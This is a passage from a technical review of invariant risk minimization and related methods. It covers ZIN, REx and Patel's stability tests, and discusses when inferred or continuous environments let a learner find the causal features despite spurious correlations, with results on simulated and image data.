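Lin and colleagues tested these choices on simulated data in which every example has a location on a square map. The invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, so only one of the two coordinates affects how often it agrees.

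| Auxiliary variable given to ZIN | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| The coordinate along which the correlation changes | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | 16.8% |
| The inputs $X$ | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | 58.9% |

The irrelevant coordinate violates the distinguishing condition and leaves ZIN no better than ERM, which reached 16.6%. The last two rows violate the preserving condition. With inputs and labels, ZIN matched EIIL (58.7%) almost exactly. It behaved differently from ERM because Lin and colleagues ran it with IRM's gradient penalty instead of the exact objective.

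### The data cannot confirm the conditions

The preserving condition refers to the direct causes, which the learner is trying to find. Lin and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the causal graph to satisfy the condition. $Z$ can influence the direct causes or the spurious features, but it must not directly influence the label or be an effect of it.

An example based on the two digit processes shows why the data cannot replace this knowledge. Suppose two archives each hold half of the digits. Shape matches the label for 80% of the digits in the first archive and 70% in the second, while colour matches it for 85% in both. These are the figures for process B with the archive as the environment, so they suggest colour is the cause.

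But process A can produce the same data if a clerk files each digit after someone has labelled it, choosing the first archive with probability 8/15 when the shape matches the label and 2/5 when it does not. Every combination of shape, colour, label and archive then has the same probability as before, so ZIN would choose colour in both cases. Yet shape is now the cause, and it looks unstable only because the archive depends on the label.

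Knowing that the archive was fixed before the labelling would rule out the clerk's influence. We often know this order, because a photograph's date and place are usually fixed before it is annotated. But knowing the order does not rule out that $Z$ directly influences the label, as when two hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis.

One can partly check the distinguishing condition from data by testing whether a feature's relation to the label changes with $Z$. If the relation does not change, the feature may be a cause or a spurious feature that cannot be detected using $Z$.

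### Time, place and annotations as substitutes for labels

The most favourable test of ZIN is the earlier simulation in which the spurious correlation changes halfway through a period. In the setting where EIIL did far worse than ERM in the worst test environment (16.8% against 57.3%), ZIN reached 85.4% using only the time of each example. IRM reached 85.5% with the true environment labels. ZIN came within 0.7 percentage points of IRM in all six versions of the simulation.

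In the map simulation above, ZIN with both coordinates scored 77.3%, while IRM with labels scored 70.0%. The labels made each quarter of the map a separate environment, although only its two halves differed. Lin and colleagues suspect that the duplicate environments made this partition less effective, and they show that ZIN merged the duplicates.

Their test on photographs is harder because no recorded variable matches the environments so closely. It uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with the person's features. The task was to predict whether a person is smiling, using training data in which most women were smiling and most men were not. ZIN was not given the gender annotation, but it could use up to seven others, including youth, blond hair and eyeglasses.

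| Method | Information about environments | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Partition based on gender | 58.1% |
| IRM | Partition based on gender | 75.0% |

Several annotations that each correlate with gender can together partly make up for the missing partition. One of the seven, high cheekbones, may also violate the preserving condition, since smiling raises the cheeks and annotators may mark the feature more often on smiling faces. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, and its lower score shows that results depend on the method as well as the information.

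On the satellite data, ZIN classified 66.1% of the African test examples correctly with latitude and longitude as $Z$, but only 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps to predict the type of land cover, which violates the preserving condition. Adding climate to the inputs of an ERM model slightly improved its accuracy on familiar regions but lowered it in Africa from 58.3% to 54.8%.

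A partition made by hand can also be less useful than the raw variable. On the house-price data, Lin and colleagues gave IRM five environments, each covering ten years of construction. Its squared error in the worst test period was 0.68, slightly higher than ERM's 0.67. ZIN, which learned its own partition from the year of construction, had an error of 0.48.

### Many small environments

A time stamp could also be used as an environment label, with each moment as its own environment. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Invariance Learning*, show that this can fail even though the learner loses no information about time. They analyse risk extrapolation (REx), a variant of IRM that penalizes differences in loss between environments. When each environment has few examples, chance alone produces such differences.

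The coloured digits show how large this effect is. Suppose each environment contains $m$ examples, and compare the error rates of two rules, one that follows shape and one that follows colour. The variance of these error rates across environments is

$$\text{shape: }\frac{0.1875}{m},\qquad \text{colour: }\frac{0.125}{m}+0.0025.$$

Only the 0.0025 term comes from the real difference between 80% and 90% agreement. If $m$ is below 25, the rule that follows shape varies more, so a method that selects the rule with the smaller variance will reject the stable feature.

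*Continuous Invariance Learning* reports an experiment that kept 50,000 coloured digits but split the two original environments into as many as 1,024, with about 49 examples each. Test accuracy fell to 51.7% for REx and 50.4% for IRM. The best of the other existing methods reached 58.3%. Merging environments from neighbouring moments would help, but doing so correctly requires knowing when the correlation changed.

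The paper's method reverses the comparison by training one model to predict the time from the features and another to predict it from the features and the label. If the features are invariant, the label should not improve the prediction. There are only two labels, each with thousands of examples, so chance has less effect. With 1,024 environments, this method reached 67.2%.

But it compares average times, which can hide some changes. If colour matched the label often at the start and end of a period but less often in the middle, the matching and mismatching examples could have the same average time. The label would then not improve the prediction of time, even though the relation between colour and label had changed.

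### Stable combinations of unstable features

Complete environment labels, with plenty of data in each environment, still reveal only the changes that actually occurred. Zhou and colleagues work out how much change is enough in a linear Gaussian model. The input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and $d-k$ are spurious, and the learner may see them only after an unknown rotation. The model is

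$$Y=\langle w^*,X_{\text{inv}}\rangle+\varepsilon,\qquad X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}Y+\eta^{(e)}.$$

The vector $\mu^{(e)}$ measures how strongly the label affects each spurious feature in environment $e$. If it is the same in every environment, the whole distribution is also the same, and the environment labels add no information.

Even if every spurious feature varies across environments, a combination of them can still look invariant. Suppose there are two spurious features, with $\mu^{(1)}=(2,1)$ and $\mu^{(2)}=(1,2)$. Each feature depends on the label differently in the two environments, but their sum equals $3Y$ plus the same kind of noise in both, so it looks like an invariant feature. A third environment with $\mu^{(3)}=(2,2)$ would show that it is not, because the sum would then be $4Y$ plus noise.

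The general condition uses the matrix

$$F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}.$$

If $F$ has rank $d-k$, the label's effect on every combination of spurious features differs between at least two environments. Zhou and colleagues prove that the invariant dimensions are then identifiable, except at parameter values where different effects cancel exactly. The rank of $F$ is at most the number of environments minus one, so this condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, or 17 if four of 20 dimensions are invariant.

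The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an exhaustive search found the four invariant features among 20 using only four environments, because it had to choose only among individual features, not all their combinations. The number of environments needed therefore depends on whether the features are already known.

Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM with linear models, which Lin and colleagues adapt to ZIN, requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments to find a representation with $r$ dimensions. With $d=20$ and $r=4$, this means at least 22. Two groups, the default in ZIN's experiments, are too few whenever the representation discards any dimension. Lin and colleagues have no guarantee for general nonlinear representations, and they note that this problem is open for IRM even with environment labels.

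*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) examines the limits of IRM. Patel cites it for the finding that IRM's objective performs worse outside the setting it assumes, and Zhou and colleagues cite it for the result that sufficiently diverse environments can make invariant structure identifiable.

The size of the changes matters as well as their number. Zhou and colleagues measure it by a number $\gamma$, which in this model grows in proportion to the largest difference between environments in the label's effect on any spurious feature. If the changes also cover all combinations of spurious features well enough, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

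$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Halving the differences between environments therefore requires four times as many examples. The theorem also assumes that the problem is statistically well behaved near the true solution, which Zhou and colleagues do not derive from more basic conditions.

In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. Random selection would also average 20%, since four of the 20 features were invariant. The evidence from images is weaker. On the coloured digits, more diverse environments raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM, which ignores environment labels, improved from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain did not depend on comparing environments. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant a weaker spurious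 correlation, which helps any method.

### Which sets pass the stability test

Even with environment labels, the direct causes are not the only set that passes the stability test. If no environment changes the label's equation, any set that contains all the direct causes and no descendants of the label also passes. Patel derives this from a basic property of causal models: given a variable's direct causes, other variables that it does not influence carry no further information about it. With ten such extra variables, 1,024 sets pass. In principle they all give the same predictions, so the choice matters mainly to someone who reads the selected set as a list of causes, rather than someone who only wants a stable predictor.

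For these to be the only sets that pass, the environments must meet two requirements, which Patel calls *parent activation* and *descendant activation*. Parent activation means that any set missing a direct cause fails the test in some pair of environments, and descendant activation means that so does any set containing a descendant of the label. When both hold, the direct causes are exactly the features that all the passing sets share.

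Process A satisfies descendant activation but not parent activation, so both the empty set and shape pass. The process in which the label produces the shape at a constant rate does not satisfy descendant activation.

Changing the distribution of every direct cause is not always enough for parent activation. Suppose a plant's growth depends on water and fertilizer but levels off when either is plentiful. If one environment supplies so much water that growth is at its maximum, changes in fertilizer no longer affect growth. In Patel's simulations, the average overlap between the reported and the true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 when parent activation held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. The method mostly returned almost no features, which is safer than returning the wrong ones. Patel acknowledges that one cannot check from data whether effects cancel in this way.

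### Errors in the test itself

A stability test on real data has to compare the label's distribution across environments among examples with the same features. Large differences between environments make them informative, but can also make the test unreliable because the environments may have few similar examples to compare.

Patel compared several test designs, including the two poorly calibrated ones mentioned earlier, on simulated data from five environments. The first column of results shows how often each test wrongly rejected the true set of direct causes under linear, monotone and levelling-off equations, against a target of 5%. The second column shows how often each test detected that an effect of the label had been added to the set.

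| Test design | True causes rejected | Added effect detected |
|---|---|---|
| Compare examples with similar predicted labels | 49%, 50%, 24% | 81% |
| Predict the environment from the features, then test what remains | 100%, 100%, 97% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 6%, 2%, 16% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, comparing examples with similar features | 7%, 6%, 9% | 28% |

The second design detects every added effect only because it rejects almost everything. Its regression breaks down when the features reveal the environment almost perfectly. Patel chose the fourth design for its more even error rates, but it misses an added effect in 72% of cases. These misses do little harm when a procedure starts with small sets and stops at the first one that passes. Such a procedure reaches the true causes before any set that adds an effect to them. The same miss rate would be a serious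 weakness for someone checking whether an existing model relies on a spurious feature.

A procedure can give the wrong answer even with a well-calibrated test, because it makes many comparisons and one false acceptance can be enough to cause an error. With 1,000 variables, four of them causes, choosing the smallest passing set recovered exactly those four in none of eight runs at a sample size of 250 and in three of eight at 2,000. Reporting only the variables common to all passing sets is more cautious, and it included no false causes at a sample size of 2,000. But at 1,000 it reported an average of 0.38 false causes per run, because its guarantee holds only when the test accepts the true set. The older linear method of Peters and colleagues recovered the exact set in half the runs at 2,000, also without false causes.

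All these results come from simulations in which the true causes are known. When Patel tried to include real data, the tests lost their calibration.

### Letting a prior choose between cause and effect

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* compares two possible roles for each predictor instead of using the yes-or-no test. In the invariant role, a predictor has one coefficient in the label's equation, shared by all environments. In the spurious role, the model treats the predictor as depending on the label, with a separate coefficient for each environment. A relation that changes between environments favours the spurious role, because a single coefficient cannot fit it.

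A stable effect of the label is harder to classify. The method's identifiability result rules out adding an effect to the invariant set if its strength relative to its noise differs between environments. If that relative strength does not differ, there is only one predictor, and all means are zero, then treating the predictor as invariant can fit the data as well as treating it as an effect. The choice then depends on the prior.

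The paper gives the prior's preference for the invariant role, in a simplified setting, as

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\tfrac12\log\tau^2+\tfrac E2\log\eta^2,$$

where $p$ is the prior probability of that role, $E$ is the number of environments, and $\tau^2$ and $\eta^2$ control how large the invariant and spurious coefficients can be. With $p=1/2$ and both variances set to 10, the prior favours the invariant role by a factor of about 3 with two environments and 100 with five. Adding environments that do not differ would therefore make the method more confident that the predictor is a cause, although they provide no evidence for this.

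If the label has other causes, the model can sometimes exclude a stable effect, but only because it assumes that the direct causes are independent of each other. If some variables have no relation to the label, the method concentrates on sets that contain the true causes and possibly some irrelevant variables, and the prior influences which of these sets ranks highest. Ordinary variable selection then removes the irrelevant variables.

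### When the search takes too long

Even when environment labels make the invariant features identifiable, finding them can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct a hard case in which the label depends on many inputs $U$ only through one hidden combination $v^{\top}U$, where $v$ has few nonzero entries. They assume that exhaustive search can find $v$ but no polynomial-time algorithm can.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into an invariant learning problem by adding a spurious input $W=\mu^{(e)}Y+\eta$, where $\mu^{(e)}$ differs between environments. The invariant direction is then $v$, and two environments are enough.

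In this construction, the spurious input is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments. Finding $v$ is hard, and it would be just as hard with one environment and no spurious input. The theorem therefore shows that some searches stay hard even with environment labels, not that comparing environments is itself hard.

The assumption also needs care because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, if the covariance between $U$ and $Y$ is proportional to $v$, one can often estimate $v$ quickly from it. In their hard problem, $v$ must be harder to estimate than this.

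A practical version of the gap appears in their simulations, where the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. The exhaustive search only had to consider 4,845 sets, because it was choosing four invariant features from 20. Choosing four from 1,000 would mean considering about 41 billion.

Patel avoids a search of that size by first selecting the ten variables most useful for predicting the label, which leaves only 210 sets of four. With 1,000 variables and a sample size of 2,000, this first step kept 84% of the true causes on average, and the stability test cannot recover the rest.
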